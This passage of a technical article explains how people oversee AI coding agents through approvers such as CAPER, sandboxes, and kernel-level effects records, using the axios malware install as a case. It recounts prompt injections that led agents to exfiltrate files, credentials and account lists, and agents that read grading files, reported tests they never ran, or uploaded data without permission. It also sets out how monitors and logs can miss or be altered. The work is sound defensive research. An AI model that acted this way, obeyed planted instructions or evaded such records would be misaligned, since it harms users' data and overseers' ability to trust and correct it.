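The results for YoloFS illustrate the problem. On SABER it left slightly more harm than no approval at all. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to credentials that had already left, which no later undo can recall. (The comparison is hard on YoloFS in another respect, because its design has a person review the accumulated file changes at the end, and the tests left that person out.)

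CAPER avoids such effects by cutting off the network. The report shows that a program tried to connect and which files it had read, but no data leaves. This works well for catching unwanted uploads, but wanted uploads fail too, and approving the command doesn't send them. The researchers suggest passing traffic through a recorder that returns placeholder responses, or allowing connections to selected sites such as package registries. A download from a registry stays in the container and is deleted with it if the approver rejects the command, although publishing a package to the same registry would still be permanent.

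*Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from external effects, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. Compensating means taking a second action to make up for the first, such as refunding a charge. *Atomix* (2026) tested delaying and compensating with workflows that sent real messages and then had to be abandoned for one of five reasons. Systems that held each message until the workflow was certain to finish sent none by mistake. The system that relied on compensation sent some by mistake in four of the five situations, because a later action can't unsend an email.

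Holding works only if the system knows which calls to hold. When *Atomix* deliberately misclassified the messages, 60% leaked because the gate never closed. For a third-party tool, that classification often rests on the description or hints that the tool's author wrote, which brings back the original problem with labels. Where the system holds a message also matters. The postmark-mcp server added its hidden recipient after the harness had passed the call on, so a hold in the harness would have shown the overseer a normal email. CAPER wouldn't have helped, because it covers only shell commands.

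Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### What a report of one run can miss

A command with a delayed effect does little while CAPER observes it. The report can show that the command wrote a hook or a startup file, and CAPER's instructions tell the approver to look for behavior set up for a later install, commit or startup. The approver then has to judge a program that hasn't run yet, much as a text classifier would, although it at least knows that the file is new. If the agent creates the file with an editing tool instead, CAPER doesn't review the edit. It would observe the effect only if a later shell command run under CAPER triggered it. CAPER can't observe a hook that runs later in a colleague's terminal.

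Some programs behave differently when they detect a test environment. The fake-interview malware that Trend Micro described stays inactive in automated build systems. CAPER partly limits this problem by keeping the result of the observed run, so a program can't run harmlessly under observation and then damage local files in a separate real run of the same command. But a program left on the disk can still act differently the next time it runs, perhaps with network access. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER, so their harm rates don't apply to such an attacker.

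The report leaves out some details. When the researchers removed the changed lines from it, harm on YoloFS-Ext rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from tools that overwrote a file, because the approver then learned only that the file's size had changed. Even the full report loses detail when changes are large. CAPER caps a report at eight kilobytes, and when there is too much to list, it groups items by folder and finally reduces them to counts. Installing a project's dependencies can write thousands of files, and one extra startup file could easily go unnoticed among them.

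CAPER records the number of events it left out and warns the approver not to treat a missing network or credential entry as proof of safety. Anyone reading a report should check that number first. A complete report on a small change is strong evidence of what the command did to local files, but a heavily condensed report on an installation is much weaker evidence, and the reader may still need to open the files.

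### Twenty false alarms for one real one

Harmful calls are rare in ordinary work, which limits how much even a good approver can help the person relying on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 calls and one is harmful. The approver flags 90% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful call | 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 999 harmless calls | 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 | 979 |

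The overseer gets about 20 false alarms for each real one, so roughly 4% of the alarms are genuine. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, since there would still be 20 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured on its staff's calls, would reduce the 20 to four. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, the 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms for each real one.

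A person who has dismissed 19 alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the twentieth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect. In the simulation, a reviewer's reliability *r* after *n* reviews is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 50 and a test set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% let through 22%. The result follows from the assumed formula, and Turan didn't measure real reviewers, but the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment points in the same direction.

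It therefore makes sense to send most alarms back to the agent, as Claude Code, Codex and CAPER do. After a false alarm, the agent has to try once more, and it often finds a safer way to do the job. In one CAPER test, the approver blocked a database migration because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

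But every attempt is another chance for a harmful action to get through. If an approver has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful attempt, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Claude Code therefore asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex also stops after repeated denials.

A team can also reduce the number of calls that need a decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who see too many routine requests to fix the sandbox boundary first instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, they can give the agent a folder for temporary files. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. For those calls, and for anything that can't be undone, the prompt should show the command along with the recipient, the exact data or the changed lines.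 In OpenAI's snapshot, only three of 10,000 actions reached the user, few enough that the overseer has time to open the script.

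## Limiting and recording what a call does

Any approver, human or model, will sometimes let a harmful call through. A sandbox limits the damage, because the operating system restricts the running program regardless of the command's name. An overseer can then check what the call did inside those limits by reading an *effects record*, the system's log of the call's processes, file changes and network connections.

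### How a sandbox holds a command

When a harness runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system starts the command with reduced permissions. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that these limits pass down the process tree, so every program the command starts has them too. In the `npm test` example, they would cover npm, the second shell, Jest, its helper processes and whatever the tests start. The operating system blocks any attempt by these programs to write to a forbidden folder, so they don't have to cooperate with the sandbox or even detect it. According to Anthropic, the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

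A limit works only if the program can't ignore it. OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows tried to block network access mainly through environment settings that sent ordinary tools to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the sandbox to run commands under a separate Windows account, with firewall rules that block the account's outbound traffic. On Linux, a command sandboxed by Claude Code can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect.

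A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could change the system to regain network access.

### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The two companies start from different defaults. The table is based on Anthropic's sandbox documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen's article.

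| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Yes | Only if the user or an administrator turns it on |
| What does it cover? | Commands and built-in file edits | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Where can a command write? | The project and temporary folders | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
| What can it read? | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can |
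| What can it reach online? | Nothing | Nothing until someone approves a site |
| Which project files stay read-only? | The Git folder and Codex's settings | Agent and editor settings, Git's hooks and settings, shell startup files |

The last row matters for delayed effects. To point Git to a folder of hook scripts, an agent has to change Git's settings, which both sandboxes block. The overseer then gets a request to leave the sandbox, which is a much better prompt than the original command.

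In Claude Code, a standing approval can remove that prompt. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching the command also approves the retry. A user who once chose to stop being asked about `npm test` may have approved running it with full access. A stricter setting turns these retries off. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, unless another setting prevents this. It has no sandbox on native Windows, and MCP servers and hooks run unsandboxed on every system.

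Sandboxes also reduce the number of permission prompts, since a harness has less reason to ask about a command that can't reach much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, stop 40% less often than others. These figures don't show which sandbox is better, because one company counted prompts and the other counted stops, and their products asked about different things before sandboxing. Both figures also measure only interruptions, which a sandbox with very loose limits would reduce too.

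Other companies have made the same choice. Cursor built a sandbox instead of a more detailed allowlist, as its *Agent Sandboxing* explains, and Zed, another editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default.

### Damage a sandbox permits

The project folder is usually the most valuable thing an agent can reach, and the agent needs to write to it. Neither sandbox would stop a build script from deleting the source code. Codex makes the Git folder read-only, so committed work should survive. Claude Code protects only certain parts of that folder, so the same script could also delete the history. A copy on another machine is the reliable safeguard. Files in the project can also cause trouble later, when the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal with no sandbox.

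Sites that the agent has to reach are harder to restrict. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine whose proxy allowed connections to few sites besides Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the key to another Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of approved sites. Anthropic concluded that approving a site grants every function the site offers, including uploads to strangers' accounts. Its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

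The same reasoning applies to GitHub, package registries and any other site where people can publish. Anthropic also warns that its proxy for Claude Code checks the site name that the program supplies against the list of approved sites and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise a connection to a site that isn't on the list.

Credentials that an agent's commands can read are the easiest problem to fix. By default, both sandboxes let a command read almost any file the user can, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that code an agent writes can use the credentials in its environment. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup but also asked Claude to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because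 the request came from the user, defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped every attempt.

In Claude Code, a user can list credentials to block or to replace with a placeholder. With a placeholder, the command never has the real value, and the proxy inserts it only in requests to approved sites. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only those that someone has listed. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that can make secret files unreadable. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available only during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

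For an install like the axios one, the outcome would probably have depended on how broad the network permission was. Codex would have asked before letting npm use the network. If the user had then allowed unrestricted access, the malware could have used it too. An allowlist containing only the package registry would have blocked the malware's first connection.

### From system calls to an effects record

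A sandbox can block forbidden actions, but it doesn't show what the permitted ones did. Harnesses keep session logs, but these are a weak record of this. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking teams of coding agents, notes that the logs are incomplete, differ between vendors, change format without notice and may contain secrets. Codex can export its tool results and approval decisions to a company's monitoring system, but OpenAI leaves this off by default, and the entry for a tool result includes only the call's duration, whether it succeeded and part of the output.

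The main problem is that a harness logs an agent's calls but not their effects. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's log would contain the one command that ran the script, but not the files it read or the addresses it sent them to.

The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, is a better place to watch. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a *system call*. This is true whatever the program is called and however it got onto the machine. On Linux, a feature called *eBPF* lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks that each one will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The agent and the programs it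 starts don't need to be changed.

An effects record made this way has three main parts:

- **Process ancestry** lists each program that started, when it started, and which process started it. By following the parents upward, an overseer can get from an unfamiliar program back to the agent's call.
- **File changes** include the process responsible for each, since a file written by npm and the same file written by a package's script mean different things.
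- **Network connections** consist of an address, a time and a process, usually without the contents.

CAPER, the approval system that judges a command by its effects, builds its reports from records like this.

### AgentSight and what came after it

A list of system calls doesn't show why an agent made them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early research system, collects the agent's exchanges with its model and the system's activity at the same time, then matches them.

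The exchanges are encrypted in transit, so AgentSight reads them inside the agent's process, just before the encryption library encrypts a message or just after it decrypts a reply. It also tracks the system activity of every process that descends from the agent, and discards the machine's other events inside the kernel. It then links a model's reply to an action by process ancestry, by timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply), and by matching text, such as a file name that appears in both. A second language model checks the combined record for anything that looks wrong.

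Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a developer's agent had to download and build a C project, whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to a stranger's server, using a command that resembled a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the session as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the task. The other two cases involved performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In the other, six agents on a shared project kept blocking each other's access to files.

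These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues didn't report how many attacks it would miss or how many harmless sessions the second model would flag. With the method, tasks took 2.9% longer on average, ranging from 0.4% for compiling to 4.9% for writing code, though each figure comes from only three runs.

AgentSight's matching can miss delayed effects. If an agent adds a job to the system's scheduler, which starts it an hour later, the match fails because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by labelling files. Each exchange with the model gets a number. When a process working on that exchange writes a file, the kernel-level monitor stores the number against the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the number.

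In a test of the scheduler case, AgentLoupe traced the later connection back to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In another test, one session planted an instruction in a file that agents read at startup, a later session obeyed it, and AgentLoupe connected the two. A Git hook that waits two weeks for a commit should be traceable in the same way. The tasks took 4.5% to 8.0% longer with AgentLoupe and 1.7% to 4.5% longer with AgentSight.

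These labels could spread too widely. If every process that reads a labelled file inherits its number and passes it on, many processes and files could soon carry the number of one exchange. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new number for each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often a label spreads wrongly or gets lost. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks links between processes and files from within the kernel, even when files are renamed.

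AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine, records system calls and network traffic, and applies fixed rules, whereas AgentSight relies on a second model. Bühler and colleagues point out that such a model can miss details, and that text planted in a program's output can mislead it. Their rules detected four of the five kinds of attack they tried and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%.

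The other experiment used 77 tasks, with three runs of each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent had also done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and had read the files used for grading in 7%. Anyone checking only the results would have been satisfied with these runs.

### The axios install, second by second

While npm still offered the malicious version 1.14.1 of axios, the security company StepSecurity deliberately installed it on one of GitHub's build machines. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner tool, working in the kernel, recorded connections, processes and file changes without blocking anything. The company made the run public, including this record of the package's effects.

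An ordinary installation of axios fetches the package and its three dependencies from npm's registry. An overseer would therefore expect connections to the registry and to whatever services the build machine itself uses. Kurmi published what happened instead:

| Time on 31 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:30:49.60 | npm starts |
| 01:30:50.91 | npm writes the `package.json` of the malicious dependency |
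| 01:30:50.95 | npm starts the dependency's install script |
| 01:30:50.98 | The script starts a download program, which contacts the attacker's server |
| 01:31:27.73 | The downloaded malware starts in the background and contacts the server again |
| 01:31:27.74 | The install script replaces the `package.json` |

The download program started less than 1.4 seconds after npm did. No person could have reacted in that time, so a record like this is useful for finding out what happened and limiting what happens next. Stopping the first contact requires a sandbox or a list of allowed addresses.

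Harden-Runner logged the second connection under a later build step, which checked whether axios had installed properly. Kurmi infers that the installation had finished long before. The file log makes that doubtful, because the install script was still running and rewrote the `package.json` a few milliseconds after the malware started. Either way, a recorder that stopped when the install command returned could have missed the second connection, so it is safer to keep recording for a while after a call ends.

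The malware had also detached itself from npm. When a process's parent ends, the process gets a new parent, normally process 1, the ancestor of everything else on the machine. Harden-Runner usually links each network connection to a build step, but it couldn't do so here. A list of running processes made a minute later wouldn't have shown a link to npm either. The log that recorded each process as it started still held most of the chain: npm, a shell, the install script and another shell.

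The malware's clean-up changed the files on the disk but not the log of earlier events, and it added new evidence to that log. The log contained two writes to the dependency's `package.json`, one by npm and one 37 seconds later by the package's own script. Harden-Runner flagged the second as overwritten source code. That write is suspicious because a package seldom has a good reason to rewrite that file just after installation.

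The malware didn't try to interfere with the recorder, so the case doesn't show how reliable the record would be if an attacker did. StepSecurity sells the tool, but anyone can inspect the public run.

Harden-Runner also caught the malware in a routine build of Backstage, a widely used open-source framework for developer portals, that installed the bad version of axios. The tool flagged the connection to the attacker's address because that address had not appeared in any earlier run. It did this without identifying the malware or tracing the connection to axios. Backstage's developers confirmed that the build ran in a sandbox and that the malicious package had not affected the project.

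### Comparing the label with the record

An overseer can turn this into a routine for any call that deserves a closer look:

1. Before the call runs, write down the effects its label implies: which programs should start, which files should change, which addresses it should contact, and whether anything should keep running.
2. Run the call in a sandbox and collect the record.
3. List every effect that goes beyond the label, and every expected effect that is missing.
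4. Find an explanation for each difference, then decide.

It helps to write the list beforehand, because almost any effect can seem reasonable to someone who has just read about it in a log. For the axios install, the comparison looks like this:

| | The label implies | The record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | npm and its helpers | An install script, a download program and Python |
| Files | The packages folder, `package.json`, the lockfile and npm's cache | A program in a temporary folder, and a package that rewrote its own description |
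| Addresses | npm's registry | An unknown server, twice |
| Left running | Nothing | A background process |

An install script alone would prove little, but a library for web requests has no need to download a program from an unknown server and leave it running. Together, these effects are enough to treat the machine as compromised. Kurmi advises rebuilding such a machine from a known good state instead of trying to clean it, and replacing every credential on it.

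Most differences will be less dramatic. If the project's documentation explains an effect, the overseer can add it to the expected list for that project, preferably with the exact address or folder. If nothing explains it, the overseer can discard the sandbox and ask the agent for another way to do the job. Some effects should end the call regardless of its label, such as reading a private key that the task doesn't need. Bühler and colleagues call rules against such effects *prohibitions*, which a single system call can violate, and distinguish them from *obligations*, which an overseer can check only after the run ends.

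Missing effects are easy to overlook. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but the record contains no test runner, the overseer can tell that the report is false without judging the agent's wording. In 17% of the tasks that passed in all three AgentSpy runs, the agents had not used the guidance developers supplied for the job. This may be harmless, since a task can have several good solutions, but it matters if the guidance contained a required check.

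The routine works best for calls with narrow labels. A formatter should read its settings and rewrite source files, so the overseer can immediately question any network connection. A test command may legitimately do almost anything, so the list of implied effects is too long to be useful. The overseer can instead compare the record with earlier runs of the same tests and look closely at whatever is new.

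Labels on ordinary actions can mislead in this way even without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent had already retrieved the right data on its own machine. It then uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site, without permission, to get a web address it could cite. The finished answer would have looked well sourced, and a record of connections would have included the upload site.

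### Problems in practice

Few people will read the record of a large install line by line. Comparing it with earlier runs leaves fewer lines to check. This worked for Backstage because a build machine repeats the same steps every day, but an agent on a developer's laptop does something different in each session, so new addresses keep appearing. A project's first run also has no earlier run to compare with. Teams will probably get the most from these comparisons in automated builds, and should settle for a few firm prohibitions elsewhere.

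**Legitimate downloads.** Some legitimate packages use an install script to download a large program. In a record, this looks much like the axios malware: npm starts a script, the script contacts another server, and a new program appears on the disk. A legitimate package should download from an address given in its documentation, save the program where users would expect it, and leave its own files unchanged. The overseer can also check whether the previous version did the same. None of these signs is conclusive, because an attacker who controls the package's usual download server can reproduce them all.

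**Encrypted traffic.** Most connections are encrypted, so a record normally shows where data went but not what it was. The malware in the axios case labelled its requests with a name resembling npm's, and an overseer who searched the traffic for "npm" might have taken them for registry requests. The destination address was better evidence than the label. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read messages before encryption, but only in programs that use an encryption library they monitor, and malware can bring its own. Recording the contents also creates a risk, because the log then holds any private data the programs sent.

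**Access to the log.** An agent can alter a log stored anywhere its account can write, including the project folder, so such a log is little more reliable than the agent's own report. Kernel tracing prevents ordinary programs from altering the log, but a program that gains administrator rights could stop the recorder or edit its files. AgentSpy collects its files inside the agent's virtual machine and copies them out after the run, so malware that had taken over the machine could in principle change them first. Sending each event to another computer as it occurs protects the events recorded before a takeover.

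Strong isolation can make it harder to record what a call does. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A team should decide how to record what its agents do inside virtual machines before relying on those machines.

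**Remote services.** A local record doesn't show what a remote service does with a request. If an agent deletes a customer's file through a cloud service, the record contains one encrypted connection to an approved address, and reading a file would look almost the same. In the Claude Cowork case, the upload to a stranger's account went to Anthropic's own service, as did all of the agent's legitimate requests. The evidence for such calls is in the service's own records, such as a mail provider's delivery log or a cloud account's list of changes. Before giving an agent access to an account, an overseer should find out whether the service keeps such a log and for how long.
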